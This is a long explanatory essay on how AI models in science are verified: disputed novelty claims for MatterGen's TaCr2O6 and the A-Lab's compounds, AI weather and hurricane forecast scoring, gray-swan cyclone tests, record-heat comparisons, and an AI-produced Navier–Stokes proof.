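*Evaluation* determines which weaknesses people can see. Cai and colleagues want developers to list their benchmarks and include comparisons with simple methods. They cite several studies in which a simple linear model, or the average of the training data, predicted the effects of genetic changes on cells as well as large models did. AlphaFold 3's benchmarks contained real complexes with intact binding sites, so they could not have revealed the weakness that Masters and colleagues found.

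*Post-analysis* covers what users do with a trained model, such as adapting it to a new task or interpreting its scores. The statement would specify the methods for which the reported results hold. A pLDDT confidence threshold that works for natural proteins may not work for artificial ones. Cai and colleagues cite a study of 614 designed proteins in which such scores poorly separated the designs that worked from those that failed.

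The proposal seems sensible, and most of it would take developers little effort. But a statement can include only the limits that someone has found. Masters and colleagues published their tests 17 months after AlphaFold 3 appeared, and still could not say which complexes were at risk. An agent could check that a protein is a familiar type with many relatives, and still receive a confident prediction of a ligand in a pocket that cannot hold it. Cai and colleagues suggest a public registry that would collect independent evaluations and known failures over time. This would help if outsiders can run the model. For IsoDDE, Isomorphic Labs would have to write nearly the whole entry itself, and disclose training data that it has so far kept private.

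## New materials: MatterGen and the A-Lab

Chemists can test a predicted material by making it and firing X-rays at the product, as two prominent projects did. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported 41 new compounds. In January 2025 a Microsoft team reported one new compound, made to demonstrate a generative model called MatterGen. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of these compounds was new. Most of the problems involved crystals in which atoms of different elements share the same positions. Materials software represents such crystals poorly, and in both projects the people checking the results missed the errors this caused.

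### How a known crystal can look new

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. Crystallographers describe it by its unit cell, a small box of atoms that repeats in every direction to form the crystal. They list which element occupies each position, or site, in the box. Suppose a chemist replaces half the sodium in table salt with potassium. If the two elements are spread over the sodium sites at random, the crystal is disordered, and a crystallographer records each of those sites as half sodium and half potassium. If they alternate in a regular pattern, the crystal is ordered, and its unit cell usually has to be larger to contain one full repeat of the pattern.

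*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the salt example to explain why "new material" is hard to define. The share of potassium can take any value from 0 to 100%, which gives a continuous series called a solid solution. Whether 10% and 20% potassium count as two materials depends on the field and the purpose. Anyone who claims a new material should therefore explain how it differs from known ones.

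Software handles disordered crystals badly because density functional theory, the standard way to calculate a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics, requires a definite element at every site. To model a disordered crystal, researchers build a larger cell and assign each shared site to one element or the other. The big databases of calculated crystals contain many of these ordered stand-ins, and MatterGen, which was trained on two such databases, can generate only ordered crystals. A stand-in often has a larger cell and lower symmetry than the real compound, and sometimes a slightly different formula, so a program that looks for it in a list of known crystals may find no match and count it as new.

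Powder X-ray diffraction can often reveal the mistake. A chemist grinds up the sample and measures how strongly it scatters X-rays at each angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and symmetry of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Ordering tends to add peaks, so a pattern without these extra peaks suggests a disordered crystal. The test fails when the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, because they then scatter X-rays almost equally.

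Chemists use Rietveld refinement to interpret a diffraction pattern. They start from a candidate structure, calculate the pattern it would produce, and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good fit does not prove that the candidate is right, since different structures can give the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues therefore want chemists to try known compounds first, including leftover ingredients and likely by-products, and to claim a new compound only if these cannot explain the data.

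### TaCr2O6

*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes how MatterGen works. Like AlphaFold 3, it uses diffusion, but it removes noise from the elements, their positions and the shape of the unit cell at the same time. The team trained it on 607,683 calculated crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell, then fine-tuned it on smaller labelled datasets so that users can request a material with a particular property.

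For the demonstration, the researchers set four target values of bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, and generated 8,192 crystals for each. Filters for novelty, stability and other criteria left 75 candidates. Experts picked four, and a partner laboratory in Shenzhen managed to make one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6. Its estimated bulk modulus was up to 169 gigapascals (GPa), against a target of 200. Microsoft's announcement, *MatterGen*, calls it "a novel material".

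The team knew about the disorder problem. According to the *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee cited the critique by Leeman and colleagues and objected that a crystal's absence from a database was not enough to make it new. Zeni and colleagues responded with a program that can recognise an ordered crystal as a stand-in for a disordered one, and they added 117,652 disordered crystals to the list it searches. In one search, for magnets made from easily sourced elements, these changes cut the number of candidates that counted as stable, distinct and new from 107 to 49. TaCr2O6 still passed. The team reported that the Shenzhen sample was disordered but continued to regard it as new.

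Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identifies the sample as TaCrO4, a compound first described in 1971. The reported compound and TaCrO4 both have the rutile structure, in which six oxygen atoms surround each metal site, and tantalum and chromium share the metal sites at random. Written with one metal atom per formula for comparison, the reported compound is Ta1/3Cr2/3O2 and TaCrO4 is Ta1/2Cr1/2O2.

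Juelsholt found that the two structures coincide when the older one is turned by 90 degrees about its vertical axis. They look different as published because their slightly stretched cages of oxygen atoms point in different directions, but crystallographers can choose how to orient a unit cell when they draw it. After the turn, the oxygen coordinates differ by 0.008 of the cell's width, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. The cells' dimensions differ by at most 0.6%, which small differences in composition and measuring conditions can explain.

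Juelsholt then re-analysed the MatterGen team's published diffraction data and found that their fit used atomic displacement values of zero. These values describe how far atoms move about their sites, and it is impossible for atoms not to move at all. The error affects the composition because atomic motion weakens the diffraction peaks. A fit that leaves out this motion can instead match the weak peaks by replacing some of the tantalum, which scatters X-rays strongly, with chromium, which scatters them less.

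| | Original analysis | Juelsholt's refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic displacement values | 0 Å² | close to 1 Å² |
| Composition | Ta0.33Cr0.67O2 | Ta0.43Cr0.57O2 |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Misfit to the data (χ², lower is better) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The zero displacement values are plainly an error, but Juelsholt's new composition is provisional because it relies on an assumed correction for an instrument that the team had not described. Juelsholt suggests measuring the sample again. Fixing the displacement values at 0.1, far lower than is plausible, still gave a tantalum share of 0.41. The ingredients don't show which analysis is right, because the laboratory mixed two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom and both analyses give products close to that ratio, with about 1.8 in Juelsholt's refit and about 2.1 in the original.

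Juelsholt's abstract slightly overstates the case by calling the two compounds identical, because nobody had reported the exact composition Ta1/3Cr2/3O2. But chemists had long known that tantalum and chromium form a continuous rutile series, from pure chromium dioxide up to about 65% tantalum, and this composition falls within it. Juelsholt accepts that a new composition in a known series can be a worthwhile discovery if its properties are unusually good. This one's are not, since its measured bulk modulus is 169 GPa, lower than the known compound's 181 GPa.

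Juelsholt also faults MatterGen for failing to propose the stiffer, known compound TaCrO4. This criticism is weaker, because the team had asked for a particular stiffness, not the maximum, and their filters would have discarded TaCrO4 if they had identified it as known.

The paper's subtitle, "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", also needs some qualification. The disordered form of TaCrO4 was in the reference list the team used to check novelty, while the training data contained at least three ordered stand-ins for it. MatterGen may therefore have produced a variation on its training examples, much as AlphaFold 3 relies on its own, but it did not copy an entry.

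Juelsholt suspects that the new matching program missed the connection because it cannot handle different choices of unit cell. A simpler explanation is that the program compared a generated crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions of their elements agreed to within about 10%. Tantalum fills a third of the metal sites in one compound and half in the other, so under that rule the program would never have compared them.

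MatterGen's other public predictions did better. Juelsholt looked for more known compounds among them and found only some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already described as probably representing disordered crystals. One is Mn5Fe3O8, whose predicted cell is 1.96 times as tall as it is wide. If the ratio is set to exactly 2, the compound's calculated diffraction pattern is identical to that of a disordered crystal with the same structure as table salt. An ordered Mn5Fe3O8 could still exist, but it is unlikely given what chemists know about manganese and iron.

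The four candidates that the experts chose for the laboratory have a poorer record. A referee pointed out that chemists had already made one of the three failures, Cr2MoO6, at high pressure in 1978. The program had counted it as new because it was missing from the crystal database. Including Cr2MoO6, two of the four candidates were either already known or belonged to a known series.

Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and no public reply from them is known. During peer review, the team had called the synthesis a proof of concept and said they were not claiming that the material was useful. The proof-of-concept defence holds for the measured stiffness, which was reasonably close to the target, but not for the claim that the material was new.

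### The A-Lab

Computers can propose far more materials than chemists can make by hand, and the A-Lab team wanted to remove this bottleneck. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that mix powders, heat them and take X-ray patterns of the products. Machine learning models trained on published papers suggest the recipes. If none of these yields enough of the target, another algorithm uses the failures to propose better ones. The team originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

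Software also interpreted the X-ray patterns. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that contain its elements. They then ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off, and took the most common answer. The share of versions that gave this answer was the confidence score. Such a score can rank the candidates the network was trained on, but it cannot show when the actual product is not among them. A second program refined the fit, and people stepped in when the fit was poor.

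Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, and the targets had been ordered versions of them. Other products had diffraction patterns that fitted known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they fitted the target. In fewer cases, the A-Lab had correctly identified its product, but other chemists had already reported it.

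The critics also objected to how the team had selected its targets. It chose crystals marked as theoretical in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. This label meant that the crystals were absent from the main database of experimental structures. But the Materials Project contains no disordered crystals, and the experimental database lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones. A target could therefore be marked as theoretical because of a gap in either database, even if the material was already known.

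*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and explain that they meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science." They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. They now report 36 successes from 57 targets and say that the same or closely related compositions had been reported earlier for many of them.

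This gives up the claim that had drawn the most attention but defends the claim that the robots made the intended materials. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. The A-Lab team counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either ordered or partly disordered form. A sample can therefore be both a known disordered compound, as Leeman and colleagues call it, and a success by the team's standard.

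Other disagreements are factual. Leeman and colleagues attribute some patterns to mixtures of known compounds, whereas Szymanski and colleagues say they had to include the target to fit the pattern in each of the 36 cases. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis after publication, which is a reason to give it some weight. The team has also published its refined patterns, so other crystallographers can check each one.

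In the copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a public archive, the one-line summary still gives the original figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, directly below an abstract that gives the corrected figures of 36 from 57. Someone who reads only the summary, or a program that collects such summaries, will get the withdrawn claim.

### Where the mistakes were made

The A-Lab is good evidence that generative models are not the main cause of false novelty. Its targets came from a database of conventional calculations rather than from a generative model, yet its team had the same problem with disorder as MatterGen's team.

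Nguyen and Cao (2026) mapped the structures of experimentally known crystals and measured how close several collections of computed crystals came to them. Real crystals that they had left out of the map came closest, as expected. MatterGen's public predictions were next, ahead of the theoretical entries in the Materials Project and well ahead of Alexandria, a database of calculated crystals that supplied most of MatterGen's training data. Closeness to known crystals suggests that a material can probably be made, but it is not evidence that the material is new. A model that stays close to known structures may be more likely to rediscover them.

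MatterGen seems able to find crystals that chemists can make. Zeni and colleagues report that it generated more than 2,000 experimentally verified structures that were absent from its training data. That was over a third of the ordered structures they had held out, although MatterGen had to generate ten million samples to find them. These crystals were already known, so this was not a prospective test.

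Returning to older methods would not solve the problem, because they also propose ordered crystals. One older method, substitution (or ion exchange), takes a known crystal and swaps its elements for others. A chemist who uses it still has to ask whether the real material is disordered. Zeni and colleagues compared substitution with MatterGen on 27 combinations of elements, counting how many of the lowest-energy crystals each method found. Substitution did as well or better with three or four elements, and MatterGen did better with five, from far fewer samples. MatterGen did worse than the older methods on combinations with no known low-energy crystals. The team told the referees that this may be because such combinations lie outside its training data.

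Automated X-ray analysis contributed to the A-Lab's errors. Leeman and colleagues consider it unreliable for now, and the correction relies on fits done by hand. But automation cannot explain the problem with TaCr2O6, because people did that refinement. They roughly followed the approach that Leeman and colleagues recommend. They tried eight alternative structures, including TaCrO4 in a different crystal form, but left out the one that mattered, the known rutile form of TaCrO4 that Juelsholt later fitted.

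Peer review nearly caught the problem. The original manuscript contained no laboratory work, and the team added the synthesis after a referee complained. A fourth referee questioned the electric charges in TaCr2O6. If chromium has its usual charge of 3+, tantalum would need 6+, which is not stable. The team took further measurements and found that some of the chromium had a charge of 4+. The referee accepted this explanation but noted that such a charge is uncommon. In TaCrO4, the usual charges of 5+ for tantalum and 3+ for chromium balance the oxygen, so this question could have led the team to the known compound. No referee mentioned the zero displacement values, which were in the team's files. Juelsholt thinks reviewers should have caught them, and checking such values is a routine part of judging a crystal structure.

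Juelsholt could find these errors because Microsoft had released MatterGen's code and training data, and the team had published the X-ray measurements. Outsiders have no such access to IsoDDE. With MatterGen, openness was more useful than an explanation of the network would have been, because researchers could find out what was in the Shenzhen sample without knowing why the model proposed TaCr2O6.

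Such errors mainly harm other chemists, who may spend time on a material that is not new, and the databases they share. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project lists a rutile form of Ta2CrO6 as experimentally verified, but the real crystal distorts into a different structure at that tantalum content. Nobody knows how common such entries are. Developers who train a new model on the database pass these errors on to it.

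Companies now predict more materials than people can practically check by hand. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals from its GNoME system. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of them and noticed the same kind of ordered stand-ins for disordered materials. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examines the GNoME paper in detail. Juelsholt cites it, among other work, for the point that a single solid solution can supply an almost endless number of "new" compositions, most of no interest to anyone.

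A crystallographer who spent one hour on each GNoME prediction would need about 1,100 working years, so some of the sorting has to be automatic. The matching program written for MatterGen is a sensible start. Its 10% rule could be loosened so that it compares TaCr2O6 with TaCrO4, but the program would then also reject some compositions worth making, because small changes in proportion can greatly alter a material's properties, as in the doped silicon used in electronics.

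## Weather and climate: when an opaque model can be checked

A forecaster who predicts 31°C for Thursday knows by Friday whether that was right, whereas chemists argued for more than two years about what the A-Lab had made. Weather services have scored their forecasts this way for decades, and they could score AI forecasts on the same scale. This largely explains why forecasters adopted models they cannot interpret. But the scores are much less informative about very rare weather, and people planning a city's drains cannot wait until 2070 to check a climate projection for that year.

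### Equations and maps

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every box, then solves the equations for the motion of air and heat to get the values a few minutes later. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. Modellers have to use approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a box.

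AI weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Developers train most of them on ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather over past decades that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations. The network receives the global weather map for one moment and learns to predict the map six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each predicted map back in. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in speed over physics-based models at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

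AI weather models still depend on physics-based systems. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most of them need ERA5 for training and a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather as a starting point. Developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations.

ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into daily service in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF put version 2 of both into service in May 2026, on the same day it upgraded its physics-based model (ECMWF, 2026). In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a single-forecast AI model, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. NOAA built the single-forecast model by further training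 a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

The AI models usually score better than physics-based ones. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. For rain, this means between half a day and a full day of extra warning. In early tests, NOAA's AI ensemble stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based one, and a hybrid of the two beat both, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Combining them probably helps because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, as docking programs and AlphaFold 3 do.

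### How forecasters score a hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours, giving its position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that the raw error is not enough, because some storms are easier to predict than others. They therefore compare the forecast's error, $e_f$, with the error $e_b$ of a simple statistical model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of earlier storms:

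$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

In 2025 the centre's two-day track forecasts in the Atlantic missed by 53 nautical miles (99 km) on average. Their skill was 72%, which implies that the simple model missed by about 190 nautical miles.

That was the first year the centre used AI models in its daily work. Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official track forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, and beat them in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. On intensity, it roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific, models built specially for hurricanes did better beyond two days.

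DeepMind's hurricane model increased its lead in track forecasting in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones across the Atlantic and Pacific. The Atlantic sample was small, as the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, Isaias, which came in October (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). Three days before Isaias reached land, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

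Consistency from one run to the next matters to people who order evacuations, as well as average error. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall but jumped about between runs. The official forecast moved gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the scores, thought it had settled on the right track sooner than DeepMind's. Jumpiness does not seem to be common to all AI models, since ECMWF's technical advisers found its AI forecasts less jumpy than its physics-based ones.

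Each of these forecasts is a prospective test, because the model produced it before anyone knew what the weather would be. A weather service accumulates thousands a year at almost no extra cost, and can sort them by region, season and type of weather. Computational reliabilism requires this kind of evidence, and few other professions can collect it so quickly.

Scoring forecasts also uncovers faults that nobody can see in the model's weights. In 2025 AIFS predicted hurricane tracks very well, but it made storms much too weak, so its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline. Forecasters therefore knew to ignore them. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 storms, cut the intensity error to about a third. Local 10 notes that the correction applies only to the single forecast so far, and that hurricane specialists rely more on the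 ensemble.

### SEEDS and the use of forecasts as statistics

Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so a single forecast soon becomes a poor guide. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, but running a physics-based model hundreds of times takes a lot of computing. SEEDS, a diffusion model that Li and colleagues described in 2024, needs less. It takes a few conventional forecasts as "seeds" and generates many more global weather maps for the same date, typically 512 in all.

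Some of these maps may show physically impossible weather. Rathkopf gives the example of hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push of air pressure nearly equals gravity. Because warm air is less dense than cold air, the temperature of a layer of air determines how thick it must be for a given drop in pressure. A generated map might contain a temperature and a thickness that are each plausible but cannot occur together. The developers of SEEDS checked some maps for coherence but could not rule out hallucinations in individual ones.

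Forecasters can tolerate this because they do not act on one map. They count how many of the maps show rain in a given place. If 30 out of 100 do, that is still not a 30% chance of rain, because the maps come from a model and are not random samples of real futures. The developers first had to correct the model's biases and then compare its probabilities with what happened on dates they had held back. One of their measures was the Brier score:

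$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability on day $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days scores 0.21 if it rains on three of them. Predicting 50% every day would score 0.25, and predicting each day correctly with certainty would score 0.

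Rathkopf adds that hallucinated maps must be fairly rare and not all err in the same direction. This condition is easier to meet for ordinary weather than for extremes. Suppose 2% of the 512 maps, about ten, are hallucinations. They can change an estimated 30% chance of rain by no more than about two percentage points. But if a storm has a true probability of 1% and all ten bad maps show it, the estimate roughly triples to 3%. Forecasters want hundreds of maps mainly to estimate the chances of such rare events, so the safeguard is weakest for the forecasts that most need it. Validation on past dates helps only if the coming weather resembles the weather on those dates.

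### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested how FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, handles "gray swans", which are physically possible events stronger than anything in its training data. Real gray swans are too rare to test on, so the team made some by deleting strong events from the training data.

The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the cyclone. The researchers deleted every ERA5 map for 1979–2015 on which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They made a control set by deleting a quarter of the maps at random while keeping the strong storms. A third set lacked only the North Atlantic's strong storms, and a fourth lacked only the western Pacific's. They trained five models on each of these four sets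 and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour (140 km/h) within a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee first weakened and then slowly recovered, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. The pattern was similar across all 20 storms. When the researchers started this version from a map showing a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

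The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A weather service could have run it for years with excellent daily scores, and nothing in its forecast for Lee would have warned anyone either. The invented audit of 10,000 outputs has the same weakness, but here the auditor also has no novel cases to sample until the disaster happens.

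Training on strong storms from one ocean partly made up for the lack of them from another. The models trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted intensification for every storm tested there, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the full version. The training data for the version without any strong tropical storms still included many equally low pressures outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues think this is because storms outside the tropics form by a different mechanism. If so, a user cannot identify an out-of-distribution case just by checking whether each value lies within the range of the training data.

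The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because developers train them in similar ways, but they did not test any.

Newer models have done well on real cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on 178 storms of hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose tracks they could score, Google's FGN model, also called WeatherNext 2, assigned a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did to the places where the storm went. But FGN and GenCast, an older Google model, both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average bias stayed within 10%.

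Some of this weakness probably comes from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Google had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational maps, which contain stronger winds, but the storms they forecast remained close to ERA5's in intensity. DeepMind's forecasts were competitive on intensity in the hurricane centre's scores, so AI forecasts do not inevitably make storms too weak. These results do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because nobody had removed the strong storms from these models' training data.

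Researchers are looking for ways to supply the storms missing from the training data. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to find small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that would have made it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Developers could add such storms to their training data, but someone would first have to show that they are physically realistic.

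### Who is better at record heat?

In a 2026 global comparison in *Science Advances*, Zhang and colleagues concluded that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, especially for heat. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argued that the earlier comparison had treated two different kinds of forecast as the same.

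Suppose the record for a place is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 36°C and a 10% chance of reaching 41°C. Developers train many AI models to minimise squared error, which here means forecasting the average, 36.5°C. Such a model will rarely predict a record, however good it is. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible day, so it shows either 36°C or 41°C. If researchers look only at days when the record was broken, they count the times the physics-based run correctly showed 41°C but leave out its false alarms.

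Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They used forecasts for all land areas in 2022 and counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. They also included a version of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble that they had corrected statistically, as weather services usually do before issuing a forecast.

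| | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records per record forecast, three days ahead (ideal is 1) | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

During extreme heat in London on 19 July 2022, every member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier was too cool. The corrected ensemble missed few records entirely, but only because it predicted too many. The two AI ensembles also missed few, and they predicted about the right number.

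This is strong evidence on record heat, and checks against weather stations gave the same result. But it covers only one year and does not settle the wind part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Forecasting a local record is also an easier test than Sun and colleagues'. A temperature that London has never had in July may be common in Madrid, so the network could have learned from similar conditions elsewhere, as FourCastNet partly did with storms in another ocean. Forecasting heat more extreme than any in the training data, at any location, would be closer to Sun and colleagues' test with the missing cyclones.

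### When the check comes too late

A model can also score well while getting some of the physics wrong. In version 2 of AIFS, ECMWF's developers improved how the model represents the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. In the previous version, the vertical motion had been too strong at the top of the atmosphere. ECMWF reports that fixing this did not directly improve the verification scores. Such an error may do little harm in a ten-day forecast, but a climate projection has to get these circulations right over decades.

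Tapio Schneider, of the Climate Modeling Alliance, distinguishes explaining the world from predicting it in *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026), an essay prompted by the debate over an AI-produced proof about fluid flow. Schneider argues that an opaque model is good enough when people can easily check its predictions, and counts both AI weather models and AlphaFold among these cases. When checking is too slow, expensive or dangerous, people have to trust a prediction before they can verify it. For example, engineers build storm drains now for the rainfall of coming decades, and a manufacturer can test-fly an aircraft only after building it. Schneider argues that this trust is justified by an "auditable causal chain" from the assumptions and data to the outcome, in which each link has known limits and scientists can test it separately.

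FourCastNet is a problem for the claim that weather forecasts are easy to check. Most days' forecasts are, but the forecast of an unprecedented cyclone is not, because people have to decide whether to evacuate before anyone knows if it was right. How well a forecast can be checked depends on how often that kind of event occurs, so forecasting a Category 5 storm in a new place is more like projecting the climate than predicting tomorrow's rain. Errors about rare events also affect different people. A poor temperature forecast slightly inconveniences many people, while a missed hurricane or an undersized drain harms those who live where the storm or flood hits.

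An older objection is that physics-based climate models are not fully auditable either. Their formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes contain coefficients that modellers adjust until the results match observations. RealClimate (2026), a climate science blog, quotes a summary of work by Elsaesser and colleagues, who used machine learning to adjust a NASA climate model. They found a set of coefficient combinations that matched satellite data better, and some coefficients that had seemed minor turned out to be crucial.

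Climate models that match past observations can still disagree about future warming. SciTechDaily's *Could Climate Change Be Worse Than We Thought?* describes a study at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, that sorted climate models by how well they reproduced observed sea surface temperatures. About a third did poorly. The rest did well but split into two equal groups, one of which predicts much more warming than the other. Duede raised the same problem with neural networks.

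A climate model whose steps can be checked may still give a wrong projection, but its doubtful steps are easier to find. A climate scientist who suspects a cloud coefficient can change it and run the model again to see how much of the predicted warming depends on it, or compare the cloud formula with measurements of real clouds. A network trained on ERA5 has no cloud coefficient to change. Finding the fault can be hard even when the formulas are explicit, because an error in one can cancel an error in another, and the astronomers modelling Sagittarius A\* could not work out which of their assumptions was at fault.

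RealClimate's *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026) similarly argues that when AI is used to add local detail to climate projections, the training data do not represent a warmer world. Sun and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Rackow and colleagues, who found that AI weather models keep much of their short-term skill under climate change. But a short-term forecast in a warmer world starts from conditions that already include the extra heat, whereas a climate projection starts from today's conditions and has to produce the warming itself.

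Schneider's position allows for AI inside the chain, as in the work on the NASA model. Machine learning helped to find better coefficients but did not replace the equations, and a climate scientist can still look up any coefficient and try a different value.

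## Mathematics and chess: can experts learn what the machine found?

Mathematicians can check a proof more thoroughly than forecasters can check a weather model, because a valid proof covers every case, including those nobody has met before. In the past few months, people have used AI to prove some of the most famous open conjectures, and a computer can confirm many of these proofs even if no person has read them. Mathematicians can therefore be almost certain that a theorem is true without knowing why, and they disagree about how valuable that is. Its value depends partly on whether experts can learn the AI's ideas afterwards. Researchers have tested this kind of learning with chess grandmasters.

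The mathematical systems are general-purpose models applied to a specialised task, whereas AlphaFold 3 and AIFS can each do only one. When one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the company emphasised that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

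The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians had asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

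On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a blow-up can happen. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs, for every positive viscosity, a fluid that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed while its kinetic energy stays bounded. A smooth outside force drives the fluid into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and the difficulty was making them cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

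The official problem has four versions, A to D. A and B say that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, and C and D say that flows can break down when a force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. Schneider points out that nobody has settled whether flows without an outside force always stay smooth. Schneider also points out that nothing infinite would happen in a real fluid, because the equations stop describing the fluid once the energy is concentrated at very small scales.

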